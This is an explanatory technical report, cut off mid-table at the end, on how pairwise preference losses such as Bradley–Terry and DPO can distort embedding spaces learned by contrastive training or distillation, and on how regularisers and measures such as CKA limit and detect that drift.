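# How preference losses can distort a trained embedding space, and how regularisation limits the drift

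## Embeddings, contrastive training and preference data

Many machine-learning models learn in stages. In an early stage, a model learns to place texts or images in an *embedding space*, where inputs with similar meanings sit close together. In a later stage, the *alignment stage*, developers fit the model to preferences: a person or another model has compared two items and marked one as better, and training raises that item's score relative to the other's. This usually brings the model closer to what its users want. It also moves embeddings that the early stage had put in useful places, and abilities that depended on those places can suffer. To limit the damage, developers add a *regulariser*, an extra term in the training loss that holds back unwanted change. (A loss is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the desired ones. Training adjusts the model's weights, its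 internal parameters, to make that number smaller.)

Both search models and chatbots can be trained in this sequence. Their losses are written differently but have the same form, and much of the distortion depends on how many items each loss compares.

### One query and three passages

An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a model assigns to an input. The model that computes it is an *encoder*. EmbeddingGemma, a small open encoder that Google released in 2025, turns any text into 768 numbers. No single number has a readable meaning. The information is in the directions of the vectors, and the usual way to compare two of them is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

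$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma model card* includes an example search for "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" One of the candidate passages, about Mars and its reddish appearance, has a cosine similarity of 0.636 to the query. Another, about Saturn, which people sometimes mistake for the Red Planet, scores 0.489, and a third, about Venus as Earth's twin, scores 0.301. A search engine that sorts by similarity therefore correctly puts the Mars passage first.

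The order of similarity scores matters more than their values, because a score is only informative next to other scores from the same model. In Google's guide *Generating Embeddings with EmbeddingGemma 2 and Sentence Transformers*, for example, a sentence about the weather in Tokyo and one about buying groceries have a similarity of 0.688.

Keyword search would handle the Red Planet query well enough, since the right passage contains the query's words, but embeddings help when the wording differs. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings, which is answered by a passage that uses the word "villain". They trained one encoder for questions and another for passages, and embedded 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance, so at search time they only had to embed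 the question and find the nearest passages. On a set of real Google queries, the top 20 results contained the answer 78.4% of the time, against 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword method.

Most search papers report a measure called nDCG@10. Each relevant passage among the first ten results adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to a total, where $i$ is the passage's rank. Dividing that total by the largest possible for the query gives a number from 0 to 1, as *LaPraDoR* (2022) explains. *BEIR* (2021), a benchmark of 18 English search datasets, uses nDCG@10 throughout because it accounts for rank and works for both yes-or-no and graded relevance judgements.

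### The contrastive loss

How does an encoder come to put Mars nearest? The standard recipe is a *contrastive loss*, which pulls matching items together and pushes other items apart. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the most common one, InfoNCE. They set it up as a multiple-choice problem: among several candidates, one is the true match (the *positive*) and the rest are *negatives*, and the model has to pick out the positive. In the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) uses, with cosine similarity $s$, the loss for a query $q$, its positive $p^+$ and $K$ negatives $p_1,\dots,p_K$ is

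$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,p^+)/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s(q,p_k)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a *softmax*, which exponentiates every score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so the candidates' shares add up to 1 and behave like probabilities. The loss is small when the positive's share is close to 1.

The number $\tau$ is the *temperature*. Cosine similarities all lie between −1 and 1, so without rescaling even a good encoder would get a fairly flat set of shares. Dividing by a small $\tau$ stretches the gaps. For the three passages:

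| Passage | Cosine similarity | Share at τ = 1 | Share at τ = 0.1 | Share at τ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mars (positive) | 0.636 | 0.388 | 0.790 | 0.949 |
| Saturn | 0.489 | 0.335 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| Venus | 0.301 | 0.277 | 0.028 | 0.001 |

At $\tau=0.1$ the loss is $-\log 0.790 = 0.235$ (all logarithms are natural unless marked otherwise). The temperature also determines how much each negative counts. At $\tau=1$, Saturn gets 55% of the probability assigned to wrong passages and Venus gets 45%. At $\tau=0.05$ Saturn gets 98%, so the loss depends almost entirely on how well the model separates Mars from Saturn.

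Labelled data normally lists only matches, so the negatives have to come from elsewhere. *In-batch negatives* provide them with little extra computation. Training processes queries in batches, each with its own positive, and the loss treats the other queries' positives as irrelevant to this one. Karpukhin and colleagues used batches of 128 questions, so each question got 127 negatives from passages that the encoder had to embed anyway. The assumption of irrelevance can fail, most obviously when two queries in a batch have the same correct passage, and some training code masks out such duplicates.

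Most in-batch negatives are easy. For the Red Planet query, they might be passages on tax law or football, which an encoder quickly learns to reject. A *hard negative* is a wrong passage that looks right, like the Saturn passage. Karpukhin and colleagues used BM25 to find passages that shared many words with the question but didn't contain the answer. Their best model used one of these per question in addition to the in-batch negatives. Hard negatives teach the encoder to rank plausible results more accurately, while in-batch negatives keep unrelated passages away from the query.

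Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that the exponentiated score that minimises InfoNCE is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$, which is how much more likely an item $x$ is alongside the context $c$ than in the pool at large. A well-trained contrastive encoder therefore carries information about where each passage stands relative to the whole pool that supplied its negatives, and a search engine over millions of passages needs that information.

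### Distillation

An encoder can also learn from a stronger model through *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher". These outputs may be relevance scores, texts the teacher writes, or its embeddings.

EmbeddingGemma 2, which Google released in October 2026, learned partly in the last of these ways. It has 744 million parameters and embeds text, images, audio and video in one space. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe a loss that takes each training input, computes the student's embedding $u_i$ and the teacher's embedding $\tilde u_i$, and penalises the squared distance between them:

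$$\mathcal{L}_{D}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|u_i-\tilde u_i\|^2$$

where $B$ is the batch size. They apply it to queries, positives and hard negatives alike. Unlike InfoNCE, this loss compares no passages with each other. It gives every input a target position, and if the student hits all the targets, it has copied the teacher's similarities as well.

Training relied almost entirely on distillation in the first two stages, which covered roughly 300 billion and 2 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word, or the equivalent for images and sound). For the last 600 billion or so, the team switched to a contrastive loss because it judged that the teacher's embedding space didn't suit a much smaller student. In a test with an intermediate version of the recipe, more distillation left the score on a benchmark of image, video and document tasks at 52.3, while the contrastive stage raised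 it to 55.5. So moving embeddings away from where an earlier stage put them is not bad in itself. But the contrastive loss still compared each query with many negatives, which losses for preference data often don't do.

### Preference pairs and rankings

A *preference pair* consists of two items for the same query or prompt, one marked preferred and the other dispreferred. Much human feedback takes this form because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one or to grade an answer on an absolute scale.

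The usual statistical model for such data is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each item $y$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ for the prompt $x$, and that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. To fit the scores to data, training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choices that people actually made. With $y_w$ for the preferred item and $y_l$ for the dispreferred one, the Bradley–Terry loss is

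$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In the planets example, suppose the score is cosine similarity divided by $\tau=0.1$ and a judge prefers the Mars passage to the Saturn passage. The scores are 6.36 and 4.89, so the Bradley–Terry probability of that preference is 0.813 and the loss is 0.207. InfoNCE gives the same loss if Venus is removed from the candidates, because the Bradley–Terry loss is InfoNCE with a single negative ($K=1$), the dispreferred passage. Kim and Baek (2025), who train the search model *Syntriever* by distillation and then alignment, note that losses for preference modelling always take a contrastive form.

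If a judge ranks more than two items, the Plackett–Luce model extends the idea. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all $M$ items, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. The probability of the full order $y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_M$ is

$$p(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_M\mid x)=\prod_{m=1}^{M}\frac{e^{r(x,y_m)}}{\sum_{j=m}^{M}e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

For the order Mars, Saturn, Venus, the first factor is 0.790, the same as the share in the InfoNCE table. The second factor, Saturn against Venus, is 0.867. The last is always 1, because only one item is left. The product is 0.686. With $M=2$ the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. A full ranking constrains all three passages, but it requires a judge to put all of them in order.

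### The same losses in a language model

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) splits the computation for each token into two parts. First, a neural network reads the prompt $x$ and the answer so far and produces a vector $h$, the final *hidden state*. Then each token in the vocabulary gets a score, which is the dot product of $h$ with that token's row in an output matrix $W$. A softmax over these scores gives the probability of each possible next token.

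This is close to the search setting. The hidden state corresponds to the query embedding, the rows of $W$ correspond to the passage embeddings, and predicting the next token corresponds to retrieving a passage. In this report, the embedding space of a language model means these hidden states and rows.

The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

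$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log\operatorname{softmax}(W h_{x,y_{<k}})_{y_k}$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden state just before the $k$-th token. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36 and log-probability −1.02.

*Supervised fine-tuning* raises the log-probability of good example answers. At each position, it contrasts the correct token with every other token in the vocabulary, much as InfoNCE contrasts a positive example with a very long list of negatives. In the standard chatbot pipeline, it comes before the preference stage.

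That pipeline also needs a way to measure how far the model has moved. The common choice is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the old model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new one gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence of new from old is 0.193. Swapping the two models gives 0.223, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Because each term is weighted by $\pi(y\mid x)$, answers that the new model rarely produces contribute little.

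The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model $r$ with the Bradley–Terry loss. It then trains the language model to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the language model from before the alignment stage. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to that copy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the reward model is unnecessary. The best solution to the combined objective has a known form,

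$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over all possible answers, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry only uses the difference. It cancels, which leaves the loss for *direct preference optimization* (DPO):

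$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

DPO is Bradley–Terry with $\beta\Delta(y)$ as the score, where $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation. When the model starts as a copy of the reference, $\Delta$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the preferred answer then gains 2 in log-probability and the dispreferred one loses 8, the loss at $\beta=0.1$ falls to 0.313. It also falls to 0.313 if both answers lose log-probability, the preferred one by 5 and the dispreferred one by 15. The loss evaluates the reference model only on the two answers in the pair.

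The planet example shows the same gap in a search model. Suppose that training on the Mars–Saturn pair lowers both similarities by 0.35. Their difference hasn't changed, so the Bradley–Terry loss is still 0.207, but Venus, at 0.301, is now the top result. The InfoNCE loss over all three passages would rise from 0.235 to 0.873 because it includes Venus, which is not in the preference pair.

The earlier training stage arranged a whole collection of passages, or a whole vocabulary, relative to each query or context. The pairwise preference loss constrains only one difference per pair, leaving nearly all of that arrangement unconstrained. Because the same weights compute every embedding, training on one pair also moves the other embeddings.

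## Drift, distortion and forgetting

*Drift* is any measured change in embeddings or outputs between an earlier training stage and a later one. *Distortion* is drift that alters the relations between embeddings on which the earlier stage's abilities depend, such as which passages lie nearest to a query. *Forgetting* is a measured loss of performance on something the model learned in the earlier stage. The amount of drift does not determine the harm, since a later stage can move every embedding a long way without damaging any ability, or damage one by moving a few embeddings slightly. Comparing old and new vectors is enough to detect drift, but detecting forgetting requires a performance test.

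*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025), a review that covers both brains and artificial networks, uses "drift" only for changes in representation that do not affect performance. It treats changes that come with better or worse performance as learning or forgetting. Most work on fine-tuning uses "drift" more broadly, for changes that may or may not be harmful.

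### Turning every embedding by 90 degrees

Take the three planet passages again, but with embeddings of two numbers instead of 768. Put the query at (1, 0) and the passages on the unit circle so that the cosine similarities come out as before: Mars at (0.636, 0.772), Saturn at (0.489, 0.872) and Venus at (0.301, 0.954). Now turn every vector by 90 degrees, so that $(x,y)$ becomes $(-y,x)$. The query moves to (0, 1) and Mars to (−0.772, 0.636). Each vector is at right angles to its old self, yet the similarity between the query and Mars is still 0.636, and the other two haven't changed either. The same holds for any rotation matrix $R$ in any number of dimensions, because $R^\top R$ is the identity:

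$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb)=a^\top R^\top R\,b=a\cdot b$$

No ranking changes, so there is a great deal of drift and no distortion.

If only the query rotates and the passages stay fixed, the similarities become 0.772 for Mars, 0.872 for Saturn and 0.954 for Venus, which reverses the ranking. This can happen when a team fine-tunes the encoder but keeps its old index of passage embeddings. Similarly, rotating a language model's hidden states changes its next-token probabilities unless the rows of the output matrix are rotated in the same way.

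### What the usual measures miss

The simplest measure is mean cosine displacement, the average of $1-\cos(h_{\text{old}},h_{\text{new}})$ over a set of inputs. It equals 1 after the harmless rotation, so a high value does not always mean damage. Averaging can also hide damage. If the embeddings of 10 passages out of 1,000 turn by 90 degrees and the rest stay where they are, the mean is only 0.01.

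Neighbourhood overlap avoids the false alarm. It is the share of an item's $k$ nearest neighbours that are still among its $k$ nearest after training. It doesn't measure margins, so a correct passage can lose most of its lead over the runner-up without changing the overlap. Averaging the absolute change in cosine similarity over all pairs of items would detect that loss.

CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares two whole sets of representations. Subtract the mean embedding from each set, then let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of inputs $i$ and $j$ in the old space and $L_{ij}$ the same in the new one:

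$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the embeddings before and after preference training. It centres each set of embeddings, computes the dot product of every pair within the set, and takes the cosine similarity of the two resulting tables. The score is 1 if the tables match up to scale, so rotating or rescaling the whole space, or adding the same offset to every vector, has no effect. Because the score sums over all pairs, the embeddings of a small group of inputs can be rearranged without changing it much.

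Effective rank and anisotropy each describe one embedding space at a time. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) defines effective rank as $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the embedding matrix's singular values after rescaling them to sum to 1. Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in use. Two equal singular values give 2, while a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 1.38. The paper defines anisotropy as the mean cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs of texts, which is high when the embeddings lie in a narrow cone. Neither measure depends on which embedding belongs to which text, so randomly shuffling the embeddings among the texts would make search results useless but leave both measures unchanged.

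KL divergence can instead compare outputs, such as the softmax shares of the passages before and after training. It does detect when a query has turned away from its passages, but it measures change only on the inputs tested and counts intended changes along with damage.

| Measure | Everything turns by 90° | Only queries turn | Passage embeddings shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cosine displacement of passages | 1 | 0 | High |
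| Neighbourhood overlap among passages | 1 | 1 | Near 0 |
| CKA of passages | 1 | 1 | Near 0 |
| Effective rank and anisotropy of passages | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| KL divergence of result shares | 0 | 1.85 (planets, τ = 0.1) | High |
| Search results | Unchanged | Wrong | Wrong |

Only a measure that compares queries with passages detects the problem in the middle column, because the queries keep their relations to each other and their displacement of 1 is the same as in the harmless case.

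### When drift, distortion and forgetting rise together

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied why language models start to get familiar facts wrong after fine-tuning on new ones. They taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, which real countries 10,000 invented places belonged to, then tested it on real places whose countries it had previously identified correctly. In one version, the invented names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In another, they were random identifiers. The model learned both sets completely, but its accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 percentage points after training on the name-like set and by 2.1 after training on the identifiers.

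The team tracked the mean cosine displacement of the hidden states for real places in a middle layer. It rose to about 5% in every run during the first pass through the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then stayed there in runs with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places. (A single vector with a displacement of 0.05 has turned by 18 degrees, and one with 0.11 by 27 degrees.) Another run with name-like places added *self-distillation*, a KL term that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a frozen snapshot from early in training. Drift again levelled off near 5%, the accuracy loss shrank to about 3 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

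Kaplan and colleagues also measured the average change in cosine similarity between pairs of real places, because displacement alone can't show whether the places moved together. The change was about 0.07 under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.02 under self-distillation, so training had distorted the arrangement of the places relative to each other.

They also built names with an intermediate resemblance to real cities. Before fine-tuning, the four kinds of name had average last-layer similarities to real cities of 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71. The corresponding accuracy losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. They explain this by treating a fact as an association between a vector $k$ for the place and an output vector for the country. A training step on a new place shifts the country scores of an old place in proportion to $k_{\text{new}}\cdot k_{\text{old}}$. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece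 therefore also raises Milan's score for Greece, while learning the same fact about a random identifier barely changes it.

Output divergence was a poor detector here. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) between the model's answers on new facts and the original model's answers on matching old facts ended at 0.68 under ordinary fine-tuning and 0.63 under self-distillation. Both runs had learned the new format, which masked the difference between them. KL worked much better as a constraint, and it only needed to cover the 76 most likely tokens at each position. When it covered 76 random tokens instead, the accuracy loss stayed at about 10 points.

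### Geometry that looks healthier while recall falls

Mohr and colleagues describe a case in which whole-space statistics would mislead. They fine-tuned a sentence encoder on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms, terms and definitions from two dictionaries, using InfoNCE and an extra loss on hard negatives. Effective rank hardly changed (247.0 before, 247.2 after) and anisotropy fell from 0.126 to 0.012, so the embeddings spread out without using more directions, which people usually count as an improvement. Retrieval of definitions also improved, with the right definition among the top ten for 65.4% of terms, up from 55.2%.

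For paraphrases of noun phrases, the same figure fell from 70.4% to 65.6%. The drop was largest for phrases whose modifier implies an unstated relation, such as "electric car", a car *powered by* electricity. The encoder ranked the right paraphrase first for 35.6% of these phrases before training and 19.4% after. For "community cup", the fine-tuned encoder ranked the correct paraphrase 864th and put "city cup" first. Phrases like "red car", whose meaning is closer to a simple combination of their words, improved from 33.2% to 40.3%. Averaged over all types, the top-one rate barely changed, from 23.5% to 23.4%, because gains on some types offset losses on others.

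The geometry statistics also failed to predict retrieval differences between two runs that differed only in the hard-negative loss. The run without the loss had an anisotropy of 0.166 and an effective rank of 193.9, against 0.015 and 239.4 for the run with it. Both values are clearly worse, but the run without the loss did slightly better on definitions (65.7% against 65.1%) and paraphrases (65.5% against 62.3%). Each condition used one random seed, so these small gaps may be noise, but the drop on relational phrases is too large to dismiss as noise.

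### Tying features to the original model

CLIP embeds images and captions in one space, so it can classify an image by finding the nearest caption, without any training on the task. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned its image encoder on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and its CKA similarity to the original model fell to 0.40. When they added a penalty on the squared distance between each image's new and original embedding, CKA stayed at 1.00. This penalty has the same form as the loss that trained EmbeddingGemma 2 to copy its teacher.

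They also used a sparse autoencoder to check which features the embeddings contained. This separate network breaks an embedding into a short list of active features, many of which correspond to recognisable things like a ladder. With the penalty, only 67% of the original features remained active, even though the CKA was 1.00. Their proposed method adds a penalty on newly activated features.

| Model | CKA with original | Feature overlap | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy on four shifted test sets (%) |
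| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.19 | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.43 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Squared-distance penalty | 1.00 | 0.67 | 82.8 | 64.5 |
| Penalty on new features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 82.9 | 64.6 |

The shifted sets contain drawings, unusual photographs and other images unlike the training data. All three ways of limiting drift scored about five points higher on these sets than ordinary fine-tuning. But the amount of drift made almost no difference among the three. The weight average kept 43% of the features and scored within 0.2 points of the method that kept 78%. Morelli and colleagues took the accuracies for ordinary fine-tuning and weight averaging from earlier papers, so those accuracies may not come from exactly the models whose geometry they measured.

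### Does less drift mean less harm?

Embedding drift often tracks forgetting. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder 48 times on satellite images or pet photographs, with different methods and learning rates, and tested how much accuracy it kept on CIFAR-100, an unrelated set of small photographs. Retained accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.96 with CKA and −0.92 with cosine displacement. Another 48 runs on textures and traffic signs gave almost the same figures. The text encoder stayed frozen, so any movement of the image embeddings was relative to fixed captions. That may partly explain why cosine displacement predicted retained accuracy so well, since rotating all the image embeddings together would have misaligned them with the captions.

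These are correlations across runs in one model family, and many of the runs differ mainly in how aggressively the model was trained. A high learning rate increases both drift and forgetting, whether or not one causes the other. Distance in weights predicted forgetting less reliably. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than one of the full fine-tuning settings did, but it kept 83.8% of the original accuracy, compared with 22.3% for that setting.

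Limiting drift does not always preserve a model's behaviour. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Anchor* that harmful behaviour could return in a safety-trained language model even when its hidden states drifted less than they do in harmless training. A limit on average drift still allows movement in many directions, and a small movement in the wrong one can be enough to bring the harmful behaviour back.

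The forgetting that accompanies large drift can also look mild or severe depending on the test. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares several ways of training language models on mathematics (the rotation in its title concerns weight matrices, not embeddings). On Qwen2.5-3B, dynamic fine-tuning, which scales each update by the probability the model already gives the token, often moved hidden states farthest. On six benchmarks outside mathematics, its average accuracy over four attempts fell by 3.5 points, the smallest loss of any method, while ordinary fine-tuning lost 6.2. When one correct answer in four attempts was enough, dynamic fine-tuning also lost 3.5 points, but this was the largest loss of any method, and ordinary fine-tuning gained 0.6.

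Performance can also collapse while the underlying representations hardly change. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the other half. But for orders of magnitude more training steps, they represented the dropped rules internally in nearly the same way as equivalent rules they had kept, and could still use the dropped rules to predict what came next. Those representations eventually diverged. The researchers report a similar delay in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one. A falling test score therefore doesn't prove that the embedding space has lost the information.

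Holding representations still can also interfere with learning. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found that anchoring an old representation suppressed drift but made later tasks harder to learn. This isn't inevitable, since ImageNet accuracy was higher with the CLIP penalty than without it. However, CLIP already had most of the features that ImageNet needs, and the penalty would probably interfere more with learning a task further from CLIP's original training.

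### What a claim of distortion has to show

A convincing claim of distortion has to link a change in the relations between the pairs that the model compares in use to a lower score on a test that relies on those relations. The pairs might be new queries and the passages in the index, images and captions, or hidden states and output rows. High displacement or low CKA isn't enough on its own to show distortion, and an unchanged effective rank doesn't rule it out.

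Cause is harder to establish, because the same training also changes answer formats and output habits. Establishing it requires a comparison run that learns the new task equally well without the suspected change. Kaplan and colleagues used random identifiers to get such a run. Theirs is the most complete of the four cases with detailed geometry, but their remedy acted on outputs and steadied the hidden states only indirectly, so it doesn't prove that the rearrangement itself produced the wrong answers. None of these experiments trained on preference pairs. They used facts, labels, definitions and worked solutions, so they show that later training can distort an embedding space, but not that a pairwise loss does.

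## What a pairwise preference loss does to embeddings

The argument that a pairwise preference loss distorts a search model's embeddings comes from Kim and Baek, who trained Syntriever. They warn that a Bradley–Terry loss in the alignment stage "may unintentionally move" good passages closer to irrelevant ones. They make the argument in a few sentences, but it rests on four claims:

1. The loss depends only on the difference between two similarity scores.
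2. Each training step therefore moves the query along the difference between the two passage embeddings.
3. The dispreferred passage is often relevant too, because it came from the model's own top results.
4. An unrelated passage that lies in the direction of movement gains similarity, and no term in the loss pushes it back.

All four hold up reasonably well. The harder question is whether the embeddings move far enough for it to matter.

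### Only the difference counts

Let $q$ be the query embedding, $c^+$ the preferred passage and $c^-$ the dispreferred one, all of length 1, so that cosine similarity is just the dot product. Call the gap between the two similarities the margin, $m=q\cdot c^+-q\cdot c^-$. The Bradley–Terry loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\log\sigma(m/\tau)$$

As in the planet example, an equal change to both similarities doesn't affect it. (Language models have a similar blind spot, since a shift shared by two answers' hidden states can leave a ranking loss unchanged.)

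*Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property. Its method tries random variations of an embedding and reinforces the ones that retrieve better. For the part of the reward that compares two documents, it keeps only the parts of a query's variation that lie along the query's current embedding or along the difference between the two document vectors. The rest is noise because it can't change which document scores higher.

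A pairwise loss can constrain embeddings a lot when it uses many pairs, but a single pair constrains them very little. Liu and colleagues compare positives with negatives across up to 20 candidates per query and combine this with a reward for nDCG@10. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that need reasoning, the combination beat InfoNCE on average. So pairwise comparisons are not inherently harmful, but they leave everything outside the candidate list unconstrained. When Liu and colleagues trained a query encoder against a full, frozen index, they noted that documents from outside the retrieved list can move into it, and they added a penalty for moving queries away from their original embeddings.

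*One Model Is Enough* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. It trains a projection that turns a language model's hidden states into search embeddings, with a stronger embedding model as teacher. Training collapsed completely when the loss distilled only the teacher's rankings. Matching the teacher's embeddings gave a Recall@10 of 0.567, and adding the ranking loss brought consistent gains. Because the projection was new and had no good arrangement to preserve, the collapse suggests that a ranking loss can't build an embedding space by itself. It doesn't show whether the loss would damage an existing one.

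### What one training step does

Differentiating the loss with respect to the query gives

$$\nabla_q\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-w\,(c^+-c^-),\qquad w=\frac{\sigma(-m/\tau)}{\tau}$$

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta w(c^+-c^-)$ to the query embedding. It also adds $\eta w q$ to the preferred passage's embedding and subtracts the same vector from the dispreferred one's. The model then rescales each embedding to length 1.

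The factor $\sigma(-m/\tau)$ is the probability the model assigns to the wrong preference. At $\tau=0.05$, the temperature Kim and Baek used, the weight $w$ is 10 when the two passages tie, 2.4 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.36 at a margin of 0.2. Most of the weight therefore goes to pairs whose passages the model can't yet tell apart.

Training changes embeddings only through the encoder's weights, so it may be unable to move a query exactly along $c^+-c^-$. The formula gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest, but the actual movement can differ. This makes the damage harder to predict but not necessarily smaller, because the same weight change also moves unrelated texts.

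### When the dispreferred passage is a good one

After distillation, Syntriever retrieves its top five passages for each training query, and a language model compares all ten possible pairs. The losing passage may well answer the query, but less directly than the winner.

Suppose the judge is consistent and ranks the five passages $c_1$ to $c_5$. The top passage wins all four of its comparisons, the second wins three and loses one, and so on down. If the ten pairs start with equal weights, they push the query along

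$$4c_1+2c_2-2c_4-4c_5$$

These coefficients add up to zero, so whatever the five embeddings have in common cancels out. If all five passages are about Mars, nothing in this sum keeps the query near that topic. The coefficients in the InfoNCE gradient also add up to zero, but most of its negatives are about other subjects, so the topic doesn't cancel and training pulls the query towards it.

There are two reasons to doubt that this does much harm. First, Karpukhin and colleagues also pushed queries away from plausible-looking passages, and their search results improved. Second, when two passages are very similar, the vector between them is short, which makes each step smaller. Its length is about 1 when their similarity is 0.5, but only about 0.45 when it is 0.9. However, a shorter vector also means the query must move further to separate the passages. A margin of 0.1 takes a movement of about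 0.1 in the first case and 0.22 in the second.

The comparison with hard negatives is less reassuring than it looks, because Karpukhin and colleagues used them alongside 127 in-batch negatives. *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2021) analyses what can happen when the only negatives are a fixed list retrieved by an earlier model. Training keeps lowering the scores of the listed passages, which can sink far down the ranking while irrelevant passages that were never on the list take the top places. This is "invisible to the loss". In the worst case, the right passage ranks almost last in the whole collection even though the training loss is zero.

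That is only a worst-case bound, but Zhan and colleagues also report that the listed negatives dropped quickly in the ranking in practice. They added a small proportion of random negatives to stabilise training. Preference pairs collected once from a model's top five results are the same kind of fixed list.

### How an unrelated passage gains

Now take an unrelated passage $n$. Before rescaling, one step changes its similarity to the query by

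$$\eta w\; n\cdot(c^+-c^-)$$

so it gains whenever $n\cdot(c^+-c^-)>0$, that is, whenever it is more similar to the preferred passage than to the dispreferred one. (Rescaling the query raises the threshold from 0 to $m\,(q\cdot n)$, which is tiny for a close pair.) The loss doesn't include $n$, so the gain costs nothing.

An example in three dimensions makes the sizes concrete:

- query $q=(1,0,0)$
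- preferred passage $c^+=(0.80,\,0.60,\,0)$
- dispreferred but relevant passage $c^-=(0.78,\,-0.20,\,0.593)$
- unrelated passage $n=(0.30,\,0.954,\,0)$

The difference $c^+-c^-$ is $(0.02,\,0.80,\,-0.593)$, and its dot product with $n$ is 0.77. The table shows the similarities after adding a multiple of this difference to the query and rescaling the query, with the passages fixed.

| Movement of the query | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated | Loss at τ = 0.05 |
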